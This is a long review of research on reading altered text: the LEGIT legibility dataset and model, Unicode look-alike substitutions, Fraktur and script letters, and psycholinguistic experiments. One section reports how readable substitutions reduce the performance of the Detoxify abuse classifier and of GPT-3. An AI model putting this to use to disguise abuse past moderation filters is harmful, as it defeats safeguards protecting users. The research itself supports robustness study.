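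The rank k is only a rough guide to how much a character looks like the original letter. Unicode has so many round characters that the 25th-closest match for an o may still look very much like an o, while the 25th-closest match for a w probably looks like something else.

### What the annotators saw

The annotators were 150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each screen showed two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. Annotators clicked the version they found easier to read, or a button for "equally legible" or "both unclear". If an annotator picked one version, Seth and colleagues counted it as legible and did not classify the other as legible or illegible.

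LEGIT uses comparisons because people tend to compare things more reliably than they score them one at a time. But seeing two versions of a word gives an annotator two sets of clues. If one version of "planet" disguises the p, the a and the e, and the other disguises the l, the n and the t, the pair shows all six original letters. An annotator could read the word from the pair and call both versions legible, even if either one would be hard to read alone. Readers of a real message see only one version, so LEGIT probably overstates the legibility of some words.

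Annotators typically spent 30 to 45 seconds on a batch of 20 pairs, or about two seconds per pair. LEGIT therefore mostly records what people can read at a glance. With more time, the annotators might have worked out some of the words they rejected.

The researchers accepted only annotators with a long record of approved work on the platform, but did not require any particular command of English. They occasionally inserted pairs that they had labelled themselves, and removed anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those labels. At the first check, 686 people failed, many of them apparently clicking at random. These checks kept out careless workers, but also favoured people who shared the researchers' idea of what is legible.

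### Moving towards the limit of legibility

If n and k vary at random, most pairs are too easy to be informative. One version may have a single odd letter while the other is unreadable. Seth and colleagues therefore collected the answers in three rounds, starting with an average n of 0.5 and an average k of 25. They used the answers from each round to make the next one harder, bringing the settings for the two versions closer together and letting them vary less. An early pair might have had two of eight letters replaced in one version and seven in the other, while a later pair might have had four and five.

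The researchers favored difficult cases when choosing the sample, so the share of legible words in LEGIT can't be used to estimate how much altered text people can read in general.

One annotator judged each pair in the training set, and three judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of the test pairs, and at least two did for 92.7%. Both figures are well above the 6.25% and 62.5% expected if the annotators had picked among the four answers at random. Some of the disagreement was mild. For example, an annotator who prefers the first version and one who finds both equally legible give different answers, but both consider the first version legible.

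The test set shrank from 4,113 pairs to a final 3,712, mainly because the researchers dropped pairs that drew three different answers.

| Part of LEGIT | Original words | Pairs | Yes-or-no labels | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,940 | 14,622 | 20,217 | 9,027 |
| Validation | 1,140 | 3,326 | 4,639 | 2,013 |
| Test | 1,520 | 3,712 | 4,774 | 2,650 |
| Total | 7,600 | 21,660 | 29,630 | 13,690 |

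If annotators preferred one version in a pair, the pair gives one ranking and one yes-or-no label, "legible" for the preferred version. Every other pair gives two yes-or-no labels and no ranking. The test set has 2,650 pairs with a preference and 1,062 without, so it has 2,650 + 2 × 1,062 = 4,774 yes-or-no labels.

This leaves out the 2,650 versions that lost a comparison, since nobody said whether they were legible. Many were probably borderline, because they were harder to read than a legible version but not necessarily illegible. The yes-or-no test is therefore likely to be easier without them.

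### Training one score on both kinds of answer

Seth and colleagues wanted a model that gives any altered word a single legibility score s. They started from TrOCR, which could not do this unmodified. Given a picture of "Mex!(0", it returned exactly those characters, while a person who knows the country reads "Mexico". The researchers replaced its output stage with one that produces a score, and gave the model a picture of the altered word next to the original. The model therefore had the original word as input, which the annotators did not have. This suits people who plan or study attacks, because they already know the original.

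The function

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which one can treat as the probability that people find the word legible. A score of 0 gives 0.5, so the model classifies words above 0 as legible. Training adjusts the model to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. The loss depends on what the annotator said about the two versions, whose scores are s₁ and s₂.

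| Annotator's answer | Loss from the yes-or-no labels | Loss from the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First version easier | −log σ(s₁) | −log σ(s₁ − s₂) |
| Second version easier | −log σ(s₂) | −log σ(s₂ − s₁) |
| Equally legible | −log σ(s₁) − log σ(s₂) | none |
| Neither legible | −log(1 − σ(s₁)) − log(1 − σ(s₂)) | none |

(The printed formula for the ranking has the two labels the wrong way round, but the text beside it describes the rule given here.)

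If the scores are s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5 and the annotator preferred the first version, the loss is 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is 0.47 + 1.70 = 2.17, and training raises s₂ and lowers s₁. When the annotator prefers one version, the loss has no yes-or-no term for the other, so the model can learn that the other is less legible without having to classify it as illegible.

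The yes-or-no labels fix where zero lies on the scale, and the rankings spread out the words on either side of it. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, raising accuracy on the rankings from 0.835 to 0.858 and the score on the yes-or-no test from 0.886 to 0.905.

### How much the number of changed letters tells

The yes-or-no results are F1 scores, which combine two proportions. Precision is the share of words the model calls legible that annotators also found legible, and recall is the share of legible words that the model identifies as such:

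F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For comparison, Seth and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only n and k, ignoring which letters had changed, their positions in the word and what had replaced them. They also tested the average pixel similarity between the original and substituted characters, and ByT5, a language model that processes text as the numbers a computer uses to store it and has no access to the shapes of letters.

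| What the prediction used | F1, yes-or-no test | Accuracy, rankings | Accuracy, rankings with similar n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only n and k | 0.665 | 0.744 | 0.642 |
| Pixel similarity | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.652 |
| ByT5 (larger version) | 0.889 | 0.769 | not reported |
| TrOCR, trained on both kinds of answer | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.757 |

The researchers infer from the gap between 0.665 and 0.905 that legibility is not a simple function of n and k. They are probably right, but the two numbers don't seem to be comparable. The trained models' precision, recall and accuracy imply that annotators found about 70% of the test words legible. A program that called every word legible would then have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.82. But the paper reports a precision of 0.512 and an F1 of 0.677 for that strategy. The simple baselines were apparently scored on words of which only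 about half were legible, so the real gap is probably much smaller.

The rankings give a clearer comparison, since guessing orders half of the pairs correctly. Using only n and k raised accuracy from 0.5 to 0.744, about two thirds of the best model's improvement over guessing. So someone who assumes that fewer changed letters make a word easier to read will usually be right, but predictions from n and k still got the order wrong for about a quarter of the pairs.

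The last column covers 1,052 pairs in which the two versions had nearly the same share of replaced letters. Fractions of 0.5 and 0.6 were close enough, but 0.5 and 0.7 were not. On these pairs, pixel similarity reached 0.652, barely above the 0.642 for n and k, while the trained TrOCR model reached 0.757. So when two versions of a word have about equally many changes, average pixel similarity misses most of what makes one easier to read. It may matter whether a substitute looks like a different letter of the alphabet, or whether the first letter is unchanged. The TrOCR model could detect such features because it processed the whole word at once, but we can't tell from its accuracy which of them it used.

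ByT5 came close to TrOCR on the yes-or-no test, even though it doesn't use pictures. Seth and colleagues suggest that its training text included similar disguised spellings, such as 0 for O. ByT5 was much weaker at ranking, where it barely beat the predictions from n and k.

All the models did worse on words that people found hard to judge. The best model's F1 was 0.960 on words where all three annotators agreed and 0.850 where only two did. It fell to 0.726 on words with more than 40% of their letters replaced. Part of that drop occurs because F1 tends to be lower when fewer of the words are legible.

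### Whole comments, and a test for GPT-3

The researchers next applied their method to running text. They used it to alter 2,000 Wikipedia comments, keeping only the alterations that the TrOCR model rated as legible, and ran the comments through Detoxify, a program that detects abuse. They compared their method with DCES, which is the VIPER method that chooses substitutes by their Unicode descriptions, and with ECES, which adds one accent to each letter.

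ECES barely affected Detoxify, unlike the language programs in the 2019 study, because Detoxify stripped nearly all the accents before processing the text. DCES and the LEGIT method both lowered Detoxify's performance, and the LEGIT method lowered it more when few letters had changed. Seth and colleagues report that DCES text became very hard to read at high n. Detoxify's errors on that text mean little because the text fails the readability constraint.

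This and Eger and colleagues' finding that readers recovered 93% of characters can both be true, because a text may be very hard to read but still recoverable with patience. Eger and colleagues' readers had unlimited time and could still see about a fifth of the original characters, whereas in Seth and colleagues' example paragraph, DCES replaced every letter it could. Seth and colleagues were also giving their own impression, which is weaker evidence than the annotators' ratings. The paragraph they compared it with was bound to look better, since they had filtered only their own alterations for legibility.

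Seth and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that newer models have long since surpassed, could recover altered words. They used 1,000 altered words from LEGIT that annotators had labelled legible, and altered the same 1,000 originals with DCES. GPT-3 received the words in lists of ten, with the answers to the first four as examples, and had to supply the other six. An answer counted as correct if it had the same stem as the original, so "connecting" was accepted for "connected". GPT-3 recovered fewer words as n rose, and did worse on the LEGIT words than on the DCES ones. A light LEGIT alteration lowered its accuracy about as much as DCES did when it replaced every letter.

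GPT-3 had to produce each word, while the annotators only had to say that they could read it. The researchers conclude that GPT-3 failed on words that people can read, but no one knows how many of the 1,000 words the annotators would have typed correctly.

### Whether a word that is legible alone is legible in every sentence

An annotator who misreads a word cannot find out. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to "ban". Anyone who sees "ban" without the original will call it perfectly legible, although the message has changed. If the other version on the screen is "mań", with a strange mark on its last letter, the annotator may choose "ban" as the easier of the two. The researchers left out three-letter words because longer words have fewer real words that differ from them by one letter. Some longer words can still be confused this way, such as "birch" with "birth" and "brunch"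 with "branch".

This is a problem for the paper's main claim about context. Readers can often guess a damaged word from its sentence, and sometimes even a missing one. Seth and colleagues therefore describe legibility in isolation as a lower bound, because a word that people can read alone should be "legible in all contexts". The claim fails for "ban" because the word is labelled legible even though the annotator read a different word from the one in the message. Most readers will correct the error in "an old ban with a grey beard", but "the ban surprised everyone" gives them no reason to.

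A sentence can also make people misread a word they would have read correctly on its own, even in ordinary print. In *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context* (2009), Slattery tracked the eye movements of 32 students as they read words with a more common neighbour, such as "brunch" (neighbour "branch"), and control words without one, such as "buffet". One sentence began "Due to the freezing rain, the", which suits "branch", but ended "was postponed a week", which does not. In such sentences, readers looked back at words like "brunch" 21.0% of the time and at the control words 11.3% of the time. When the beginning of the sentence already ruled out the neighbour, as in "Everyone said the food at the", the rates were 8.8% and 6.5%.

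The students looked at "brunch" no longer than at "buffet" when they first reached the word, as one would expect if some of them misread it as "branch" without noticing. Slattery treats the difference in how often they looked back, nearly ten percentage points, as a minimum estimate of how often people misread the word.

That estimate may be too high. Harris, Rich and Rigby point out in *Contextual constraint and lexical competition* that in such experiments, the text that ruled out the neighbour often came straight after the critical word. A reader who looked back might have been correcting a mistake, or might have read "brunch" correctly and still needed a moment to dismiss "branch". When they put neutral words between the critical word and that text, they found signs that readers slowed down before anything in the sentence had ruled out the neighbour. They expect that readers sometimes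 misread the word and sometimes read it correctly but need time to dismiss the neighbour. In a more direct test they describe, Gregg and Inhoff (2016) had people read aloud sentences that favoured the neighbour. People said the more common word in place of the rarer one 6% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 1% of the time.

These readers had clear print. Altered letters give weaker evidence, so the sentence should have more influence. Here is an invented example. Suppose someone disguises the third letter of "brunch" in such a way that its shape favours u over a by four to one. A reader who combines the evidence correctly multiplies these odds by the odds from the sentence:

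odds of "brunch" = odds from the shape × odds from the sentence.

| Where the word appears | Odds from the sentence | Combined odds | Probability of "brunch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, both words equally common | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| In a sentence about food | 10 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| In a sentence about a storm | 1 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 29% |

Readers would probably judge the word legible on its own. The sentence about food makes them more likely to read it correctly, but the one about a storm leads them to read it as "branch".

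The lower bound is therefore reasonable as a statement about averages. People usually write words that fit their sentences, so over many sentences, a reader who uses context well will do at least as well with it as without it. Seth and colleagues intended the bound to hold for every sentence, but it does not. It also doesn't carry over to other fonts, since the annotators saw every word in GNU Unifont. The claim is safest for long words with no similarly spelled alternatives, such as the paper's example "lexicographic". It is hard to think of a sentence that would make a reader mistake that for another word.

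## Script and Fraktur letters: the same letter in an unfamiliar shape

Readers can probably still recognize a long word such as "lexicographic" when a few of its letters look odd. On social media, people often put every letter of a word into a script, Fraktur or double-struck style, as in 𝓫𝓪𝓷𝓴, 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 and 𝕓𝕒𝕟𝕜. No published experiment seems to have directly measured how well people read such text, so most of the evidence comes from research on unfamiliar typefaces.

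### Why Unicode has these letters

Mathematicians and physicists use letter styles to tell symbols apart. A script ℋ can stand for the energy of a system and an italic 𝐻 for a magnetic field, and both may appear in one formula. Beeton, Carlisle and colleagues (2025), in *Unicode Support for Mathematics*, a draft revision of a Unicode technical report, give the example

ℋ = ∫ dτ (εE² + μH²).

If a program drops the letter styles, ℋ becomes H, and H then appears on both sides of the formula. A mathematician would read it as an equation to solve for H instead of a definition of ℋ.

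To preserve such distinctions in plain text, the Unicode Consortium gave the letters of each style their own code points. Most are in the Mathematical Alphanumeric Symbols block (U+1D400 to U+1D7FF), added in 2001. Another 24 were already in an older block, Letterlike Symbols, including ℜ, the sign for the real part of a complex number. The Consortium kept those where they were and left their positions in the new alphabets empty.

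The Unicode Consortium meant these letters only for formulas. According to Beeton and colleagues, they "are not intended for use in non-technical text", and a 2003 version of the report contains the same restriction. Even in a formula, a variable whose name is a whole word should have ordinary letters, because a row of single-letter symbols usually means multiplication, so 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 is strictly the product of four quantities. Cook (2018), in *Fraktur symbols in mathematics*, makes a similar point about LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with mathematicians. Its Fraktur command produces symbols and is no substitute for setting text in a Fraktur font.

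People use script and Fraktur letters as decoration, probably because many social media sites don't let them choose a font. The style is part of the code point, so it survives copying and pasting into a post or user name. Di Cristofaro describes such characters as widespread on social media and notes that typefaces help build brands. To see how these characters affect text-analysis software, Di Cristofaro collected every post that 13 fashion brands published on Instagram in 2022.

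Some styles are closer to ordinary print than others. A double-struck 𝕜 is a plain k with an extra line. Script letters resemble handwriting, which most people have some practice reading, although the capitals can have confusing loops. Several Fraktur letters have a different basic shape from their ordinary printed forms.

### Fraktur letters that look like something else

An untrained reader may see no letter at all in a Fraktur shape, or may see a wrong one and read on without noticing.

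| Letter | Form | What an untrained reader is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| k | 𝔨 | No letter, or a t |
| Capital A | 𝔄 | A U |
| Capital V | 𝔙 | A B |
| Capital I | ℑ | A J, or no letter |
| Long s, in old print | ſ | An f |

These are judgements from the shapes in common fonts, since nobody seems to have counted how often people make each mistake.

The Fraktur k has a tall stem with a small loop or hook near the top instead of the two long diagonal arms of a modern k, so a reader looking for the arms may not recognise it as a letter. The stem and the short strokes across it can also make it look like a t. This mistake is easier to catch in 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 than in 𝔨𝔦𝔫, because "bant" is not a word and "tin" is.

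Readers are more likely to mistake a Fraktur capital for another letter than to have no idea what it is. 𝔄 has no pointed top, and its two upright strokes look like a U, so "As" at the start of a sentence can be misread as "Us". The real Fraktur U, 𝔘, differs from it only in details that a reader has to learn. 𝔅 and 𝔙 are also very similar. An untrained reader will probably read 𝔅 correctly but read 𝔙 as a B too, turning "Vest" into "Best".

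Even people who know Fraktur can confuse its I and J. Beeton and colleagues say that a mathematical font must make the two distinguishable, and they reject the more ornate forms as inappropriate. In a font where the two letters look the same, a reader could not tell "Ian" from "Jan".

The long s (ſ) was an ordinary letter in both Fraktur and Roman type, and English printers used it until about 1800, but it is not in the mathematical alphabets. The bar of an f crosses the stem, while a long s has at most a small stub on the left. Modern readers tend to miss this difference, so "ſame" looks like "fame". Printers did not use the long s at the end of a word, so a reader who knows this can at least be sure of a final f.

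### Letter identity and pixel counts

The Unicode Consortium names ℜ "BLACK-LETTER CAPITAL R" in its character charts and lists plain R as its equivalent. A rule based on letter identity uses these equivalents, as NFKC does, so it accepts ℜ for R, 𝔨 for k and 𝔙 for V whatever their shapes. The script ℛ and the double-struck ℝ are also listed as equivalent to R, so the rule treats all three the same, even if some are harder to read than others.

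By contrast, a pixel rule like the one in *ShamFinder*, which allowed a difference of at most 4 pixels, would almost certainly reject a k whose arms are replaced with a loop. But it also rejects 𝕜, which nearly everyone can read, because the extra line adds too many pixels.

A looser rule that picks the nearest shape, however far away, could match 𝔙 with B. That would correctly predict what an untrained reader sees, while the letter-identity rule correctly predicts that someone who knows Fraktur will read a V. To predict what a person will read with either rule, we need some information about what that person has learned.

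### Familiar shapes or familiar typefaces

Fraktur was normal print to people who grew up with it. *You read best what you read most* (Nedeljković, Jovančić and Pušnik, 2020) reports that Otto von Bismarck claimed to read Gothic type, the family that includes Fraktur, faster than Roman. In 1539 the Flemish punchcutter Joos Lambrecht complained that country people could not read their own language in Roman type because they did not recognise the letters. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that much of the difficulty comes from lack of practice.

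Practice could help readers either by teaching them common letter shapes, which they then recognize in other typefaces, or by giving them time with a particular typeface. Beier and Larson (2013), in *How does typeface familiarity affect reading performance and reader preference?*, tried to separate the two. To measure how common a letter shape was, they used a method from the type designer Adrian Frutiger, who overlaid eight widely read typefaces to find their shared "skeleton".

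Sixty native English speakers from two London colleges took part, in two groups of 30. Each person read text in a well-known typeface, a new typeface with common letter shapes, and a new typeface with uncommon shapes for a few letters, including a, n, s and t. Those four letters had a correlation of about 0.5 with the skeleton, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the other typefaces.

The readers took a two-minute test in which they marked the word that made each short paragraph absurd. In one paragraph, school attendance laws were "under the guidance of the grocery clerk". They then read short stories in the same typeface for 20 minutes and took the test again with new paragraphs.

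| Typeface | Group | Paragraphs before | Paragraphs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, well known | 1 | 6.12 | 6.80 |
| Spencer, new with common shapes | 1 | 6.48 | 6.42 |
| PykeNeue, new with uncommon shapes | 1 | 5.78 | 6.52 |
| Helvetica, well known | 2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Pyke, new with common shapes | 2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| SpencerNeue, new with uncommon shapes | 2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Both groups read reliably faster after the 20 minutes, and neither showed a reliable difference between typefaces. Beier and Larson conclude that exposure affects reading speed and common letter shapes do not.

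The second half of that conclusion is too strong. In both groups the uncommon typeface had the lowest score before the stories, 6% to 11% below the other two. With 30 readers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The effect of exposure is also less clear because scores for Times and Helvetica rose too, although these readers had seen both typefaces for years. Beier and Larson suggest that readers need time to get used to tight letter spacing, or that the eye keeps adjusting to any typeface for a while. People may also have become better at finding absurd words.

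Beier and Larson's choice of letters limits how well their findings apply to Fraktur. They wanted to study strangeness separately from difficulty, so they used uncommon shapes that had proved as legible as the common ones in an earlier test. A message in Fraktur has many letters that are both strange and hard to recognise, such as 𝔨.

The readers also disliked the uncommon shapes. They rated whether they would enjoy reading the typeface in future on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave the uncommon shapes a median of −2 at first and the others between 1 and 2. Beier and Larson point out that outside a laboratory, people stop reading when it becomes uncomfortable.

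### An eye-tracking study with a stranger alphabet

Nedeljković and colleagues thought Beier and Larson had changed too few letters, so they designed Grid Sans Unicase, which mixes capital and small forms in a single alphabet. They compared it with Arial and with Grid Sans, a new typeface whose letters have the usual basic shapes. Eighty-four native speakers of Slovenian each read one typeface. An eye tracker recorded how long their eyes rested on a text of about 150 words, before and after ten minutes of other reading in the same typeface. The researchers removed one outlier from each group, leaving 27 readers per typeface.

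| Typeface | Seconds before | Seconds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 36.1 | 35.6 | −0.5 |
| Grid Sans | 33.7 | 32.9 | −0.8 |
| Grid Sans Unicase | 37.3 | 34.7 | −2.6 |

Only the change for Unicase was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Nedeljković and colleagues conclude that exposure and a common skeleton both make a typeface easier to read.

Their evidence for exposure is reasonable, although they did not test whether Unicase readers improved more than the others. For the skeleton, they report no test of reading times between typefaces. One can make a rough check from the published averages and standard deviations. The Unicase readers started 1.2 seconds slower than the Arial readers, and the standard error of that difference is about

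√(12.3²/27 + 9.6²/27) ≈ 3.0 seconds.

A gap of 1.2 seconds could therefore easily be chance. The 3.6-second gap between Unicase and Grid Sans is about 1.5 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of two. The skeleton may well matter, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

Unicase is also much closer to normal print than Fraktur is. Anyone who can read capitals already knows most of its shapes, and only seeing them among small letters is new. After ten minutes, its readers did as well as readers of Arial. Someone who has never seen 𝔨 has to learn which letter it is before practice can make reading it faster.

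### How much decoration readers tolerate

Script capitals often have long strokes and loops that an ordinary letter lacks. Thiessen, Keage and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Typeface Complexity on Automatic Whole-Word Reading Processes*, tested how much of this people can ignore. They made four typefaces from one skeleton, each with longer strokes than the last, and measured their complexity C from the length of a letter's outline, P, and the area of its ink, A:

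C = P²/A.

A solid square has a complexity of 16, because its outline is four times as long as one side. The test letters averaged 100 in the plainest typeface and 117, 137 and 158 in the other three.

Two hundred people, all with some university education, saw the words "red", "blue", "green" and "brown" in four typefaces on their own computers and pressed a key to identify each one. Only the most complex typeface slowed them, by about half a standard deviation compared with each of the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another.

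In a second task, people had to name the colour of the letters and ignore the word. Most people find this hard when the two don't match, as when the word "brown" is in blue, because they read the word automatically. Participants named the colour of mismatched words slightly faster in the most complex typeface than in the plainest one, probably because they read the word less automatically, so it interfered less.

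Readers of ordinary text would probably tolerate less decoration. These participants knew that only four words could appear, and "red" and "brown" differ enough in length that readers can tell them apart without identifying every letter. The typefaces also kept the ordinary letter shapes under the extra strokes, so the result applies best to double-struck letters and the simpler script letters, which also add lines to a familiar shape. It applies less to 𝔨 and 𝔄, because their basic shapes are unfamiliar.

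### Font tuning and mixed styles

When people read a typeface, their visual system quickly adjusts to its regular features, such as the height of a b compared with an a. Psychologists call this font tuning. Sanocki and Dyson (2011) explain in *Letter processing and font information during reading* that the proportions a reader picks up from some letters help in identifying the next ones, as long as the typeface stays the same.

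Most of the evidence in their review comes from strings of unrelated letters, where knowing words doesn't help. In a 1987 experiment by Sanocki, people checked whether each string contained a false letter, one with a part added or missing. They usually answered over 100 milliseconds faster when all the letters came from one font than when two fonts alternated. In a 1988 experiment, the strings appeared only briefly, and people identified letters more accurately when the font was consistent.

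The effect of mixing fonts depends on how the fonts differ. In a 2006 study that Sanocki and Dyson describe, Gauthier and colleagues mixed two fonts within strings of three letters. People made more mistakes when the fonts differed in the length of the upper and lower strokes relative to the body of the letter. Mixing left-leaning with right-leaning letters, or solid with outlined ones, made no difference.

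Bold type also seems to be harmless. *Guiding the Gaze* (2025) compared ordinary text with Bionic Reading, a format that mixes bold and plain letters within words. The 53 participants, most of them reading in a second language, averaged 131.1 words a minute with ordinary text and 130.8 with Bionic Reading. Sanocki and Dyson leave open whether mixing ordinary text fonts of the same apparent size has any effect, because such fonts have nearly the same proportions.

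Script, Fraktur and double-struck letters differ from one another much more than two text fonts do. The word 𝔟𝓪𝕟𝔨 uses all three styles, and what a reader learns about proportions from the 𝔟 doesn't help with the 𝓪. Mixing styles probably prevents tuning, though nobody seems to have tested this with these characters.

Mixing styles also makes the letters harder to learn. If every k is written as 𝔨, a reader has to work it out only once, as with VIPER's ê, but if the next k is a script 𝓴, the reader has to start again. A message in one unfamiliar style should therefore get easier to read as it goes on, while a message in many styles may stay about as hard as at the start.

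Tuning seems to require expertise, so how soon it would begin in Fraktur is uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues found it in English readers looking at English letters and in Chinese readers looking at Chinese characters, but people who could not read Chinese showed no tuning to Chinese fonts. An English speaker new to Fraktur falls between these groups, knowing the alphabet well but not these letterforms.

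Longer training might remove most of the disadvantage. In *A New Font, Specifically Designed for Peripheral Vision*, people spent several hours on reading and recognition tasks that included Eido, a font with new letterforms. Afterwards they read sentences from a French novel about as fast in Eido as in Courier, with no reliable difference. But the experimenters had simulated a blind spot in the readers' vision, which may have slowed reading so much that the font made little difference.

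### Fraktur is missing from the experiments

The closest thing to a direct test used Old English, a blackletter typeface related to Fraktur. In *The effect of word frequency, word predictability, and font difficulty*, Rayner, Reichle and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of young and older adults as they read sentences, half in Times New Roman and half in Old English. The font affected the eye movements of both age groups. So did how common and predictable certain words were, which means that knowledge of the language mattered too.

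This confirms that blackletter is harder to read than a common typeface, at least for people used to the common one. But the experiment did not compare readers with and without training in blackletter, and eye movements during whole sentences can't show which letters people confused. Old English is also familiar from newspaper mastheads and diplomas, so some of its shapes were probably less strange to these readers than 𝔨 would be.

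There seems to be no published comparison of trained and untrained readers of Fraktur. Running one would be harder now than fifty years ago, because Germany officially abandoned Gothic type in 1941 and the people who learned to read mainly in Fraktur are now about ninety or older. Historians and genealogists who work with old German print could take their place, although they learned Fraktur as a second form of the alphabet.

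The experiments on altered text don't cover the mathematical letters. The character sets of VIPER and LEGIT end well before these letters in Unicode order, and *ShamFinder* counted pixels only for characters allowed in domain names, which excludes them.

The only exceptions are the letters that Unicode already had. The 24 in the Letterlike Symbols block are eleven script letters, seven double-struck capitals, five Fraktur capitals (ℭ, ℌ, ℑ, ℜ and ℨ) and an italic h. None is a lowercase Fraktur letter, and most letters in ordinary text are lowercase. VIPER and LEGIT could in principle have used these 24 letters, but neither study reports how well people read them.

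The long s (U+017F) is within both ranges, so readers in those studies may have seen it, but there are again no separate results for it. The raters who judged Unicode's official list of look-alikes may have seen some of the newer mathematical letters, but they did not have to name any of them.

The finding that readers recovered at least 93% of characters therefore can't be applied to text in Fraktur or script. Measuring how many people can read 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 would require asking people to read it, preferably with some of them shown only the 𝔨.

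## Words against pseudowords: experiments that isolate knowledge of the language

Comparing people's answers for 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 with their answers for 𝔨 alone would show how much the rest of the word helps. Psychologists have run similar experiments with accented letters, warped letters, letters cut in half, and digits in place of letters. They often compare words with pseudowords, pronounceable strings that mean nothing, such as "agimo". Readers can use the letter shapes in both, and with real words they can also use their knowledge of the word.

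### Two explanations of how people read distorted letters

According to the Local Combination Detectors model, which Dehaene and colleagues proposed in 2005, practised readers have layers of neurons that respond to larger and larger pieces of text. The early layers respond to lines and curves, and later ones to letter shapes, then to letters regardless of font or case, and then to groups of letters. The detectors at each level tolerate some variation, so the neurons for A may also respond to the 4 in M4TR1X. Because information flows mainly upwards, from lines to letters to words, a reader can recognise a slightly misshapen letter without knowing the word it belongs to.

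In the interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981, information also flows back from words to letters, an influence psychologists call lexical feedback. Suppose a reader has made out the first three letters of 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 but not the last. The b, a and n partly activate every known word that fits them, including "band", "bang" and "bank". These words strengthen their own letters, so d, g and k gain support in the last position. The letter t gains none, because "bant" is not a word. Competing letters also suppress one another, so k can become more active than t even if the shape slightly favoured t at first.

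Either model can explain why people manage to read a distorted word, but the two make different predictions about pseudowords. Write T for the time people need to respond, or for their error rate. The cost of a distortion is then

cost = T(distorted) − T(normal).

If tolerant letter detectors alone explain how people read look-alike letters, those letters should impair the reading of words and pseudowords about equally, because the detectors process the same letters in both. If feedback from known words also helps, the impairment should be smaller for words, since a pseudoword has no entry in memory that could support its letters.

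In the lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and answer "yes" if it is a word and "no" if it isn't. They may reach the two answers in different ways, which complicates comparisons between words and pseudowords. Some researchers therefore compare common words with rare ones, since both require a "yes". Common words become active in memory sooner, so feedback should protect them better against distortion.

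Supporters of the detector model also accept that people who struggle with very bad handwriting may pay extra attention and draw on their knowledge of words. The two accounts disagree mostly about milder distortions and the first moments of reading.

### The word superiority effect

In the 1880s, the psychologist James Cattell found that people identify words more easily than strings of unrelated letters when they see them only briefly. For decades, nobody could rule out that people were guessing the letters they hadn't seen. Someone who sees T, A, L and E in TABLE can supply the B, but a missing letter in TJQPZ could be any letter.

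Reicher (1969) and Wheeler (1970) solved this problem by giving people a choice between two letters. *Can the word superiority effect be modulated by serial position* describes Reicher's version, in which people briefly saw a four-letter word, a four-letter nonword or a single letter, followed by a mask and two possible answers. After WORD, for example, the choice for the last position might be D or K. Since WORD and WORK are both words, knowing English doesn't help people choose between them. People were still more accurate with words than with nonwords, which psychologists call the word superiority effect.

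Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* that the effect depends on these matched pairs of letters. When Johnston had earlier asked people to report the letters without choosing between two options, words had a much larger advantage. Jordan and colleagues treat the extra advantage as contamination because they want to measure perception alone. But someone trying to read an altered message can guess, so the forced choice understates how much language helps in practice.

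*Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification* (Lally and Rastle, 2022) measured the effects of context and letter shape in one experiment. Its 72 English speakers saw words, pseudowords and consonant strings, usually for 33 to 67 milliseconds, and then chose which of two letters had appeared. After "snow", they might have to choose between n and the similar letter h, or between n and the dissimilar t. All three letters make a word there (snow, show, stow). The same letters make pseudowords in "snum", "shum" and "stum", and consonant strings in "znsq", "zhsq" and "ztsq".

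The odds of a correct answer were 1.86 times as high in words as in pseudowords, and 1.98 times as high in pseudowords as in consonant strings. They were 0.78 times as high when the wrong answer looked similar to the right one as when it looked dissimilar. Suppose a reader is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) with a pseudoword and a dissimilar wrong answer. With the same kind of wrong answer, that reader would be right about 85% of the time with a word and 60% with a consonant string. With a pseudoword and a similar wrong answer, the reader would be right about 70% of the time.

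Lally and Rastle conclude that knowledge of spelling matters more than similarity of shape. That holds for the letters they used, but even their "similar" pairs were only moderately alike, averaging 4.19 on a seven-point similarity scale, compared with 1.22 for the dissimilar pairs. If two letters had the same glyph, readers could not tell them apart by shape at all.

Context and letter shape both mattered. The researchers had also expected the extra confusion from similar letters, compared with dissimilar ones, to be smaller in words than in pseudowords, but they found no such difference. The experiment was large enough to detect a substantial difference reliably, but not a small one.

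If feedback exists, it seems to come from whole words, not from familiar parts of words. In *Does the reading brain possess top-down connections from morphemes to letters?*, Mlinarič, Grainger and colleagues (2026) tested 100 French speakers in each of two experiments. People were no better at identifying a letter in "cojuste", which begins with a real prefix, than in "sojuste", which does not.

All these experiments used normal print, so they show that knowing a word helps people identify its letters, but they don't test whether it helps people recognize misshapen letters.

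### Invented accents and shifted letters

Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch (2023), in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš*, directly tested how readers repair altered letters. They made pseudowords by swapping the second and fourth letters of real Spanish words, so that "amigo" (friend) became "agimo". In the altered versions, such as "ãmîgô" and "ãgîmô", accented letters that don't exist in Spanish replaced about two thirds of the letters. Forty-four Spanish speakers saw each string for 750 milliseconds and then chose which of two letters, such as A or U, it had contained.

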